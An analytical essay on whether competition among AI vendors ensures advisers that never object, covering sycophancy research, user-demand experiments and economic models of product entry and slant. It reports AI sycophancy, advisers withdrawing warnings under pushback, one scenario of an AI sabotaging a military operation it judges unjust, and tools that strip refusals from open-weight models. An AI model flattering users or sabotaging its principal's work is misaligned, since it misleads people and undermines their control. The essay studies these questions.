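# Whether competition between vendors guarantees a supply of AI advisers that never object

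## What it means for an AI adviser never to object

An AI adviser is a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) that a person or organisation consults before making a decision. That person or organisation, which makes the final choice, is the adviser's principal. Principals consult these systems about illness, marriage, investments and corporate strategy. Short of refusing to help, an adviser can protect its principal from a bad decision only by saying that the decision is bad. A principal who dislikes hearing that can go to another vendor. If competition always produces a vendor whose adviser gives no such warning, then warnings protect only the principals who choose to keep an adviser that gives them.

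Most tools give no warnings. "A hammer doesn't push back," the philosopher William MacAskill said in a podcast interview that Robert Wiblin published in 2026. An AI that only carries out instructions doesn't either, but it can also plan, draft contracts and write the memo that persuades the board, so it can carry out a bad decision competently.

A Delaware lawsuit shows how an executive can turn to an AI adviser when his lawyers object. Krafton, a South Korean game publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and agreed to pay a further $250 million if the studio hit financial targets. 404 Media's *CEO Asks ChatGPT How to Void $250 Million Contract, Ignores His Lawyers* reports that Krafton's chief executive later used ChatGPT to plan how to push out the studio's head, against the advice of his legal team. On 16 March 2026 the Court of Chancery found that Krafton had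 breached the purchase agreement by dismissing three executives without cause and seizing control of the studio (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*). The two sides later settled, The Next Web (2026) reported.

One proposed protection is to build AI advisers that improve the principal's judgement. In *The importance of AI character*, an essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect AIs to advise political leaders and chief executives on almost all of the world's most important decisions. They list whether AIs "push back against ill-informed or reckless ideas or instructions" among the traits that will affect the quality of those decisions. Lukas Finnveden illustrates the stakes in an earlier Forethought essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He writes that his probability of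 an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, because hardly anyone in power wants a takeover to happen.

MacAskill and Davidson also raise this worry as the main counterargument to their own essay. Users set on a course will typically ignore pushback or tell the AI to behave differently, and competition may reward companies that sell compliant systems. In one of their scenarios, an AI sabotages a military operation it judges unjust, and the customer replaces it with a competitor's model that just follows instructions. Finnveden similarly suggests that people may welcome a new method of finding the truth while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, and oppose it once they learn that it won't. Jaquiery and Yeung note in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* that psychologists have found people give more weight to advisers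 who tend to agree with them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that building useful systems will eventually be easier than getting people to trust the right ones.

MacAskill and Davidson reply to this worry that a user might find an AI's encouragement to reflect mildly annoying and still not bother to switch. That seems right for most users most of the time. The reply is less convincing for a principal who has already decided and needs only one vendor willing to agree.

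### Five replies to a ruinous plan

Suppose the founder of a software company wants to buy a rival for $200 million. Her company has $40 million in cash and earns $10 million a year, while the rival loses $5 million a year. She would spend all the cash and borrow the other $160 million at 10 per cent. The combined company would earn $5 million a year and owe $16 million in interest, so it would fall $11 million short in its first year with no cash left to cover the gap. She describes the plan to five AI advisers, makes clear that she loves it, and asks each to draft the offer letter.

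| Adviser | Reply | Objects? | Drafts the letter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuser | Declines to work on acquisitions and offers no view of this one | No | No |
| Plain objector | The interest would sink the company, so she should not make the offer | Yes | Yes |
| Warm objector | Acknowledges how hard she has worked and why the rival tempts her, then gives the same figures and the same verdict | Yes | Yes |
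| Flatterer | Calls the plan visionary, then lists among its risks a shortfall of $11 million a year with no cash to cover it | Yes, weakly | Yes |
| Supporter | Calls the plan sound and supplies reasons for it | No | Yes |

An adviser objects when it says that its principal's belief or plan is wrong or unwise, whether or not it then helps. A never-objecting adviser supports whatever its principal is inclined to believe or do, however bad the case for it. Only the supporter fits that description. The refuser doesn't object either, but it gives no support, so the founder leaves without a letter.

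A single reply is not enough to tell whether an adviser belongs in the supporter's row. If the rival had been cheap and profitable, an honest adviser would also have approved the deal, in much the same words. The claim that an adviser never objects covers its responses to both good and bad plans, including when the principal directly asks it for problems.

### Objecting and refusing

Refusal means declining to carry out a request. It is easy to confuse with objection because chatbots often do both at once, but an adviser can do either without the other. The clearest account of how to object without refusing is in Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note with draft text for the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Under the draft, an adviser that disagrees should state its view directly, give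 the reason and move on. The decision belongs to the user, so the adviser should still help if the user wants it to, unless the request would breach its rules against causing harm.

The note gives the example of a senior executive who must divide computing power between teams and wants a way to present giving the AI safety team a minimal share. In the model answer, the adviser takes a few sentences to dispute the executive's dismissal of that team's concerns, then supplies an honest way to present the small allocation. The plain objector in the founder's case does the same.

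When the note's author put such scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the systems often went straight into a detailed analysis of the question as posed and rarely asked whether the user was approaching the decision properly. The author calls these conclusions very tentative, after a couple of days' work. A founder who asks only how to finance her acquisition could therefore get an excellent financing plan but no advice on whether to buy. The adviser may have raised no objection because it read her question narrowly, and it might well object if she asked for its opinion of the deal.

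Refusing a request is different from objecting to a plan, so counting refusals is a poor way to find out how often an adviser objects. Makers who advertise a model as "uncensored" are promising fewer refusals, but a model that will draft anything may still warn that a deal would bankrupt the company. A model that refuses every request about weapons or drugs may approve a legal but ruinous acquisition without objecting.

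### Flattery, warmth and hedging

Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, who study AI advice on economic decisions, distinguish two kinds of sycophancy, which LaMontagne explains in *AI Sycophancy*. In numerical sycophancy, the answer moves away from the facts and towards the user's belief. In verbal sycophancy, flattery, reassurance and tone make the user feel good about an answer, whether or not it is right. If the founder believes that the rival will earn $15 million next year, and the evidence points to another $5 million loss, an adviser that forecasts an $8 million profit is numerically sycophantic. An adviser that forecasts the loss but tells her she has a genius for deals is only verbally sycophantic.

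The flatterer in the table is verbally sycophantic, because it falsely calls the plan "visionary", but it still gives her the number she needs. The warm objector is not sycophantic, because it is kind about her effort and her reasons, which are real.

Some evidence suggests that most of the harm from sycophantic advice comes from its content rather than its delivery. Cinoo Lee, a co-author of a 2026 study of such advice in *Science*, told reporters that making the delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same "made no difference" (Fortune, 2026). An experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues separated validating language from one-sided facts. The validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable and the chatbot more likeable, while the one-sided facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which summarises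 that experiment, also reports that training a model to be warm makes it substantially more sycophantic. So a vendor that tries to build a warm adviser that still objects may end up with one that objects less.

Rathje's one-sided facts also show a gap in the MIT split. A supporter could give the founder only true figures, such as the rival's customer numbers and the size of the market, and leave out the interest bill. Without changing a figure or offering any praise, it would still give her only the case for buying.

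It is harder to say whether hedging counts as objecting. "Every acquisition carries risk" sounds cautious, but an adviser could say it about any deal, good or bad, so it tells the founder nothing about hers. The $11 million shortfall would not appear on a list of risks for a sound purchase, so the flatterer does object by mentioning it. The objection is weak, because a founder who enjoys the first paragraph may never take in the fourth bullet point.

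An adviser that never objects can still contradict its principal, because it supports the principal's inclination, which may differ from their words. In an example from Cheng (2025), a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did nothing wrong. The reply rejects the user's stated belief but gives the comfort they were hoping for. Similarly, if the founder confessed that she was probably being reckless, the adviser would tell her that she was being bold.

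An adviser can also object and then back down. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back contained sycophancy, against 9 per cent of the others. The figures are observational, so they do not establish that the pushback caused the difference. An adviser that warns the founder once but withdraws the warning when she gets irritated has technically objected, but it leaves her in about the same position as the supporter would.

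### What the word "sycophancy" covers

The usual term in this area is sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear rather than to the evidence. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) explains that in Athens the word came to refer to people who brought false accusations for personal gain. That meaning included a motive, but research on AI has mostly dropped it and treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output. "Objecting" and "supporting" are also best read as patterns in output, with no motive implied.

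Even when its definition leaves out motive, the word covers many behaviours. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or subtly. Dividing positions into verifiable and subjective ones, and the person into traits and emotions, gives eight kinds. The numbers below are counts of papers, and one paper can appear in several cells.

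| Deference to the user's | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiable claims | Abandons a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| Opinions and values | Adopts or endorses the user's view (30) | Frames, hedges or omits in favour of the user's leaning (16) |
| Traits | Praises the user's ability, character or work (12) | Defers or lowers its standards (1) |
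| Emotions | Endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not (11) | Comforts, or avoids feedback that may cause discomfort (5) |

They then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Some 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the researchers agreed much less about what it is. The group's average rating was very reliable (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but any single expert's rating was much less so (0.18). Deference to a user's position scored about the same whether open (1.13) or subtle (1.20). Deference to the person scored 1.15 when open but only 0.14, close to neutral, when it took the form of tone, softened feedback or avoided criticism.

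An adviser that keeps quiet about the founder's interest bill to spare her feelings never objects, yet these experts did not reliably call that kind of silence sycophantic. The flatterer does object, even though almost anyone would call it sycophantic. Sycophancy and never objecting overlap but are not the same, so when a vendor announces that it has reduced sycophancy, its adviser may or may not object more often than before.

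The same problem affects measurements of sycophancy. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give way when users dispute a fact, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests how far models validate users who ask for personal advice. Batzner and colleagues add that none of the studies in their earlier review had measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

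### Where a principal could get one

The founder can turn an existing model into a supporter instead of looking for one ready-made. The simplest way is to use a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business or user gives a model before the conversation starts, to tell the adviser to back her decisions and leave out criticism. A stronger method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on a smaller set of examples, which here could be conversations where the adviser always approves. MacAskill and Davidson list both among the ways users can overcome an AI's character.

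Who can block these routes depends on who holds the model. Frontier vendors, the few companies that train and sell the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They run those models on their own computers and can set terms for customers. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its replies, so the founder or a small firm working for her could fine-tune the model without asking its maker. Companion platforms sell an AI character as a friend, partner or confidant, and customers are free to ask it about an acquisition.

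MacAskill and Davidson support each side of this divide in two footnotes. In one, they write that many companies will build products on the same few underlying models, and that the companies that make those models will ultimately decide how wide a range of characters the products can have. In the other, they make an exception for open-weight models, which users could fine-tune for themselves if those models come close to the frontier.

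## The argument that some vendor will always sell one

OpenAI made GPT-5, launched in August 2025, less sycophantic than its predecessor. So many users complained that the company brought the older model back. In *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a forum thread about the launch, one commenter thought OpenAI's choice hardly mattered because Meta, xAI or a smaller firm using open-weight models would take "the sycophancy option" anyway. On this view, a vendor whose adviser objects protects nobody, because its customers will go to another vendor.

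Some makers of open-weight models would welcome a supply of advisers that never object. In his May 2023 post *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford wrote that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model". He compared the AI on his computer to his toaster and his car, and said that when he asks it a question, "I do not want it arguing with me". NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing refusals from open-weight models. He dislikes that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Both men mostly have refusals in mind rather than objections, though Hartford's remark about arguing comes close to a request for an adviser that never objects.

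The blogger Sean Goedecke expected a race to the bottom when he wrote *The case for regulating AI companions* in mid-2025, after xAI had added flirtatious companion characters to its Grok chatbot. He guessed that OpenAI would follow if the characters made money, but said he would be surprised if Anthropic or Google did. The economists Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic about market forces. They note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) that companies could build more sycophantic models and currently choose not to.

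Conlon and Schwardmann disagree with the forum commenter less than it seems. They looked at models from eight AI companies, while the commenter's argument requires only that one company, anywhere, be less restrained.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Some vendor will always sell a never-objecting adviser" could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
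| Existence | At least one such adviser is on sale somewhere | One product that goes on supporting plainly bad plans |
| Access | Anyone who wants one can get it | Its price, where it is on sale and how much skill it takes to use |
| Parity | It is nearly as capable as the best advisers | Its scores on the tests that frontier models take |
| Prevalence | Most people who take advice from AI use one | Usage figures |

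People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. A consultancy could fine-tune a supporter for a single client only, which would prove that one exists without giving the founder access to it. She might find a suitable model free to download but lack the hardware or skill to run it. If her company's IT department approves only one vendor, she may have access at home but not at work.

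Access to a supporter also doesn't guarantee that it will match the best models. According to NPR, the International AI Safety Report estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones. A supporter built on an open-weight model would probably be at least that far behind. The gap hardly matters if the founder wants a persuasive offer letter, but it could matter a good deal if the rival's owners negotiate with the help of a frontier model.

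An adviser that never objects might have few users even if it were as good as any on the market, because most people never change their default settings. MacAskill and Davidson reply that users won't bother to switch over a little annoyance. That reply is about how many people would use such an adviser, so even if it is entirely right, it doesn't settle whether one would exist, whether people could get it, or whether it would be as good as its competitors. An adviser can also be popular without being as good as its competitors.

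For an informal test in *The Age of AI Flattery*, the researcher David Rozado simulated 2,400 conversations in which a user challenged a model's answer, and had another model check the reply for flattery. Some systems flattered the user in about 10 per cent of replies and others in more than 50 per cent, so buyers can already choose between more and less flattering systems. The test doesn't establish that any of them never objects. When the simulated users pushed conspiracy theories, such as mind control through 5G, the models offered some validation in only 3 to 20 per cent of replies. Rozado worries that competition will push developers in general to put market share ahead of honesty, which is closer to a claim about how common flattering systems will be than to a claim that some vendor will always sell one that never objects.

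The "always" in this argument is easier to satisfy than it seems, because a downloaded model stays on its user's disk whatever its maker later decides. A single release can therefore keep an adviser that never objects available for years, though it can't match the best models for long because they keep improving.

### The five premises

The reasoning behind these predictions rests on five premises:

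1. **Demand.** Enough principals want a never-objecting adviser to repay someone for selling it.
2. **Cost.** A vendor can make one cheaply.
3. **Upstream control.** No company that supplies the underlying model can stop the vendor.
4. **Reputation.** Fear of a bad name does not deter every vendor.
5. **Law.** No legal bar works in practice.

If all five hold, somebody can profit from selling such an adviser and nobody can stop them, so sooner or later somebody will sell one. The last step assumes that somebody notices the opportunity, which seems likely with such a simple product.

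Weak premises are enough to show that an adviser that never objects will exist, but it takes much stronger ones to show that such an adviser will be both easy to get and nearly as capable as the best models.

| Premise | Enough for existence | Needed for easy access and parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | A few thousand buyers, or one maker who wants it for himself | Enough buyers to repay work on a top model |
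| Cost | Some way to train out objections, even if the model loses skill | A way that leaves its skill intact |
| Upstream control | One usable model that its maker cannot take back | A frontier vendor's permission, or open-weight models that keep up |
| Reputation | One vendor with no name to lose | A vendor that principals trust with serious decisions |
| Law | One seller beyond the law's reach | A seller that can trade openly in the principal's own country |

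The argument tends to overlook that a vendor with no reputation to lose also has little to reassure a chief executive, who would have to share her acquisition plans with it. Customers with the most at stake may therefore be the least willing to use the vendors that least fear scandal.

### Counting vendors

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the number of vendors. Suppose that n vendors decide independently whether to sell a never-objecting adviser, and each does so with probability p. Each stays out with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay out with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one sells is therefore

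1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 5 vendors is 10 per cent likely to sell an adviser that never objects, the chance that at least one will is 41 per cent. With 300 vendors, the chance is 99.8 per cent, even if each is only 2 per cent likely to sell one. Good behaviour by the leading laboratories is therefore weak evidence that no vendor will sell one.

The calculation goes wrong when the vendors' decisions are linked. Suppose all 300 build on one supplier's model, and there is an even chance that the supplier forbids never-objecting advisers and can enforce the ban. The chance that at least one vendor sells such an adviser is then half of 99.8 per cent, or about 50 per cent. Even with ten times as many vendors, it would stay at about 50 per cent. But if 150 of the vendors could turn to an open-weight model whose maker has no say in how they use it, the chance would rise to 97 per cent.

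Besides a supplier, the 300 vendors share much the same public and, within one country, the same laws. If hardly anybody wanted an adviser that never objects, or if a ban stopped every vendor from selling one, adding vendors wouldn't make one easier to get. Concern for reputation varies more from firm to firm, since a scandal that alarms Google may not worry a company of three people. Nobody has measured p for any of these vendors, so the percentages illustrate the argument and are not estimates.

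### When selling one pays

A vendor that needs to cover its costs will enter the market only if

buyers × yearly margin per buyer ≥ yearly fixed cost

The margin is what a buyer pays minus what it costs to serve her. Fixed costs, such as wages and training, stay the same no matter how many buyers there are.

Suppose a hypothetical vendor fine-tunes an open-weight model into an adviser that never objects, with fixed costs of $300,000 a year. It charges each subscriber $10 a month and spends $5 of that on computing, which leaves a margin of $60 a year, so it needs 5,000 subscribers to break even. If 50 million people in its market take advice from AI, that is one in 10,000 of them. A second vendor that trains its own frontier model for $1 billion a year would need nearly 17 million subscribers at the same margin, or a third of the market. Demand for an adviser that always agrees could easily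 be enough to keep the first vendor in business but far too small to cover the second vendor's costs.

Economists have long known that markets leave some tastes unserved. Michael Spence explained one reason in *Product Selection, Fixed Costs, and Monopolistic Competition* (1976). A seller usually can't collect everything its buyers would be willing to pay, so a product can lose money even when it is worth more to buyers than it costs to make.

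Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supporter for company founders would cost a vendor a fixed $250,000 a year, with no cost per user. A hundred founders would pay up to $2,000 a year for it, and another 900 would pay up to $100. Together they value it at $290,000, more than it costs. But a price of $2,000 brings in only $200,000, from the hundred keenest founders, and a price of $100 brings in $100,000 from all of them. No single price covers the cost, so nobody sells it. Spence's analysis implies that products with high fixed costs and a few very keen buyers are especially likely not to be offered. A vendor that could negotiate a separate price with each founder could cover the cost, and sellers of business software often negotiate that way.

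Joel Waldfogel's *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007) turns the point into a general complaint about markets. Milton Friedman had praised markets for letting each man have the colour of tie he wants, whereas in an election the minority must accept what the majority chose. Waldfogel replies that when fixed costs are high, markets work rather like elections, and people get what they want only if enough others want it too. In American radio, for example, Black and white listeners tend to prefer different kinds of station, and in cities with larger Black populations, Black listeners have more stations aimed at them and listen more. People with rare diseases face the same problem with drugs.

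Spence and Waldfogel show that a market does not serve every taste. Their results depend on fixed costs, and a system prompt costs almost nothing to write, so they are weaker evidence against the claim that some vendor will sell an adviser that never objects. The results apply where fixed costs are large, as with frontier models, so they count more against the claim that such an adviser would be on par with others than against the claim that one would exist. Waldfogel also treats people as worse off when their tastes go unserved, but the founder might be better off if nobody would sell her an adviser that always supports her.

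Competing vendors may also sell similar products. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites a result by Raghavan (2024) that competing generative models tend towards similar content, although stronger competition can counteract this. A market with many vendors can therefore offer less variety than their number suggests.

However, the entry condition is too strict for people who don't need to make a profit, such as someone who makes a supporter for his own use and so needs no buyers. Hartford put his uncensored models online for anyone to download. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reports that a leading venture capital firm has paid for work of this kind.

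### Sellers that slant towards their buyers

The entry condition concerns whether a product reaches the market. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005) uses a mathematical model to examine how competition affects the content of newspapers whose readers like to see their beliefs confirmed.

In the model, a newspaper learns a figure d and prints d + s, where s is the slant it adds. A reader who believes the figure is b dislikes slant for its own sake, and also dislikes reading a report that is far from b. If χ measures the first dislike and φ the second, her total displeasure is

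χs² + φ(d + s − b)²

The slant she dislikes least is s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ). It closes part of the gap between the facts and her belief, and the more she cares about confirmation, the more of the gap it closes.

In this model, the founder takes the reader's place. The evidence suggests the rival will lose $5 million next year, but she believes it will earn $15 million. If she cares equally about accuracy and confirmation, her ideal adviser splits the difference and forecasts a profit of $5 million. If the evidence suggested a loss of $50 million, the same adviser would forecast a loss of $17.5 million, and she would probably notice that something was wrong. The adviser repeats her $15 million forecast regardless of the evidence only if she puts no value on accuracy (χ = 0). The model therefore predicts a lot of slanted advice, but it predicts an adviser that never objects only for a buyer who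 doesn't mind distortion.

Mullainathan and Shleifer find that competition does little to reduce slant. When all readers share the same belief, two rival newspapers slant exactly as much as a monopolist would, and the rivalry only lowers the price. When readers' beliefs are spread between two extremes, the rivals move apart, because newspapers with different audiences compete less on price. Each then slants its news to suit a belief one and a half times as far from the centre as that of its most extreme reader. A careful person who buys both newspapers can still work out roughly what happened, because they slant in opposite directions.

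That last protection may not carry over to AI advisers. A newspaper prints one edition for all its readers, but an adviser learns from the founder's first message what she hopes to hear and can slant its answer to her. For each user, the market would then resemble the case where every reader shares her belief. A second adviser would slant its answer the same way, so the founder would learn little by consulting both.

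All this assumes that buyers want confirmation. Mullainathan and Shleifer work out what happens if readers want their beliefs confirmed. If readers want only the truth, newspapers in their model don't slant the news.

### When competition rewards good advice

A more hopeful theory assumes a user who cares only about making the right decision. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that competition can give such a user excellent advice even if every vendor would like to mislead her, as long as the vendors want to mislead her in different directions.

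In one example, a doctor consults medical AIs sponsored by two drug companies, A and B. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. If every patient gets one drug or the other, averaging the companies' interests cancels their commercial biases and leaves only the patients' health, which is all the doctor cares about.

The general condition is that the user's interests lie close to the convex hull of the vendors' interests, meaning the set of all weighted averages of them. Write uₐ(a, y) for the user's payoff when she takes action a and the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for vendor i's payoff. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

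|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − uₐ(a, y)| ≤ ε

The smaller ε is, the better some mixture of the vendors matches the user. No single vendor has to match her well.

The result closest to an ordinary market concerns what Collina and colleagues call the best-AI selection game. Each vendor commits to an adviser, meaning a fixed rule for responding in conversation. The user examines all the advisers and uses only the one that will lead to the best decisions on average. In any equilibrium (where no vendor could gain by changing its own adviser), she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser.

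The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the advice the doctor gets were worse than a perfectly aligned adviser's by more than 2ε. Either company could then win her over by offering the aligned adviser. In equilibrium neither company wants to, so each must like her present prescriptions at least as much as the ones she would write with the aligned adviser. But the average of the companies' interests matches the doctor's to within ε, so she can be at most 2ε worse off with her present prescriptions, which contradicts the supposition.

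Collina and colleagues also tested whether mixtures of imperfect models match a user better than single models do. They prompted a language model in 100 different ways to judge 1,000 moral scenarios, and compared the judgements with those of a target model that stood in for the user. The best weighted mixture of these versions had about 52 per cent less error than the best single version. In simulations of the selection game, adding a second vendor usually benefited the user significantly. Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as highly stylised, and they assume that users draw the right conclusions from what the advisers tell them.

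The theory doesn't apply to the principal the forum commenter has in mind, a founder who pays to be agreed with. If it applied to everybody, his worry would matter much less, because principals would pick good advisers and vendors would have reason to supply them. But in the theory, the user's payoff uₐ(a, y) depends only on what she does and on the state of the world. Two conversations that end with the founder buying the same company in the same market therefore count as equally good, even if one adviser flattered her and the other told her she was a fool.

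Adding agreement to her payoff would probably reverse the result. The adviser best aligned with her would then be a supporter, and the same pressure that leads vendors to offer good medical advice would lead them to tell her what she wants to hear. Collina and colleagues don't prove this, but their argument applies whenever a vendor can win a user by offering what she values most.

Even for users who care only about outcomes, the theorem guarantees a good adviser but doesn't rule out bad ones. If two vendors already offer the doctor the best possible advice, a third can sell a supporter without disturbing the equilibrium, because she will ignore the supporter. The averaging also helps only with biases in different directions. If every vendor earned more when its customers went ahead with their plans, no set of weights would cancel that bias.

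### Personalised and anonymous advisers

A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), allows for many users who want different things. It compares personalised advisers, which can follow a different rule for each user, with anonymous ones, which follow the same rule for everybody. Account-based chatbots that remember their users are personalised, while open-weight models count as anonymous because anyone can download the same one.

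With personalised advisers, a version of the convex-hull condition is enough to protect every user. The condition requires each vendor's interests to split into a separate part for each user, so that a vendor can compete for one user without affecting the others. With anonymous advisers, every user can be left uninformed even when the same condition holds.

Collina and colleagues prove the second point with a construction, illustrated here with example numbers. One of ten boxes holds a prize. Each of two users can open one box, for a payoff of 0.9 if it holds the prize, or walk away with 0.1. Vendors A and B both know where the prize is. Vendor A gets ⅓ if user 1 opens the right box and ⅔ if user 2 walks away. Vendor B has the same payoffs with the users swapped.

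If the vendors must give every user the same answer, each prefers to reveal nothing. A vendor earns ⅓ if it tells both users where the prize is, and ⅔ if it stays silent and both walk away. Uninformed users do walk away, because a blind guess is worth 0.09 to them and leaving is worth 0.1. They could have had 0.9. If the vendors can personalise their answers, vendor A can tell user 1 without telling user 2, and vendor B can do the reverse. Both users then find the prize.

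On this theory, open-weight models might be poor advisers for people who want good decisions, but they would have no such trouble serving people who want agreement. A model that never objects can follow a single rule, which is to support whatever the user's message shows they seem inclined to do. The same downloaded model can support one founder who wants to buy a rival and another who has decided against it.

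### One seller is enough

The argument so far has relied on rivalry between vendors, but a vendor with no rivals might also sell an adviser that never objects. In an earlier post, Goedecke imagined a "friendliness" slider that lets users set how agreeable a model is. A monopolist could charge for the most agreeable setting.

A monopolist would be better placed than any new entrant to sell an adviser that never objects, because it has already paid for the underlying model. Suppose it has 50 million customers, and 1 per cent of them would pay an extra $2 a month for an adviser that always takes their side. That would bring in $12 million a year, and the change might require only a few paragraphs of system prompt. Customers who want objections would keep the ordinary version, so the monopolist could serve both groups. Mullainathan and Shleifer's monopolist behaves in much the same way when its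 readers agree with one another, slanting as much as two rivals would and charging more for it.

Goedecke argues that OpenAI, which has competitors, was already serving both kinds of customer in mid-2025. He says GPT-4o was more sycophantic than o3 because it had to appeal to a mass audience, whereas professionals would have found a more sycophantic o3 less useful.

Competition still affects the odds. With a single vendor (n = 1), the at-least-one formula reduces to p, and that company's refusal keeps the product off the market. If the company is 10 per cent likely to sell, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody can buy the product. With five such companies deciding independently, that chance falls to 59 per cent.

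## Whether enough people want an adviser that never objects

A vendor that has to cover its costs needs customers who want what it sells, however many other vendors there are. Two teams published experiments in 2026 whose results seem to conflict on whether people want an adviser that never objects. In one set, people trusted a chatbot more and were more willing to use it again when it took their side. In the other, people liked a chatbot slightly less when the researchers made it more flattering.

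Asking people directly doesn't help much, because few say they want agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. The experiments test what people like once they are talking to a chatbot, which can be quite different from what they say they want.

### Approval against condemnation

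The evidence for strong demand comes mainly from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 leading models approve of what users have done or plan to do. Their test material included 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which forum readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

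Humans approved of the user's action in 39 per cent of the requests for personal advice, and Cheng and colleagues put the models' rate 48 per cent higher. The models approved about 58 per cent of the time if that figure is a relative increase, or 87 per cent if it is a gap in percentage points.

Judging by the other test material, the headline figure is almost certainly a gap in percentage points, although the main text doesn't say so. The models approved in 51 per cent of the Reddit cases, where readers had sided with none of the posters, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models also approved of 47 per cent of the harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49, the headline figure. If the figure is a gap in points, ordinary AI models approve of people's conduct more than twice as often as human advisers do when someone asks for personal advice.

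Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, and read one reply. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. Participants who got the agreeable replies rated them 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They also trusted the adviser more and rated their likelihood of coming back 13 per cent higher. In the live chats, they ended up about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends.

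These results are weaker evidence of demand for never-objecting advisers than they seem, because the agreeable chatbot's rival was told to condemn users whatever they had done, and hardly anyone would choose to go back to such an adviser. In their earlier preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that, for the live chats, they told the agreeable version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and its rival to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

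The agreeable version approved of users about as often as the leading commercial models did when the researchers gave them the same conversations. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer something like ChatGPT to an adviser that criticizes them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a neutral version, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

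### More flattery than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann started from an ordinary level of agreement and increased it. They recruited 1,510 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each of them ten of 30 decisions. In some, participants chose how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. In others, they estimated what a company would earn. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

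One version of the chatbot had a system prompt that imitated the style of products like ChatGPT. The more flattering version added an instruction to make participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable the chatbot was on a five-point scale, and chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1 per cent of participants, so the answers had some consequence.

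Participants rated the flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They chose to keep it 1.5 percentage points less often, a weakly significant difference (p < 0.10). The quality of the underlying model had an effect more than three times as large. Participants who talked to GPT-5.2 chose to keep their chatbot over 5 percentage points more often than those who talked to the older GPT-4o.

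The extra flattery may have gained nothing because it made the advice less informative. In the ordinary version, 62 per cent of the considerations raised supported the participant's leaning, but the other 38 per cent still had an effect. People who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone, and they made smaller errors on questions with a right answer. In the flattering version, the supportive share rose to 77 per cent, and the advice had almost no effect on people's choices.

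Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned. Only six correctly predicted both that it would pull people back and that extra sycophancy would weaken that pull. The forecasts concerned decisions rather than demand, but they are a reason to be wary of confident intuitions about the effects of flattery, including the intuition that most users will want it.

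Participants also seemed to want help more than comfort. When they could choose which decisions to discuss with a chatbot, they chose to use it more often for complex problems and problems with a right answer, and less often for moral ones.

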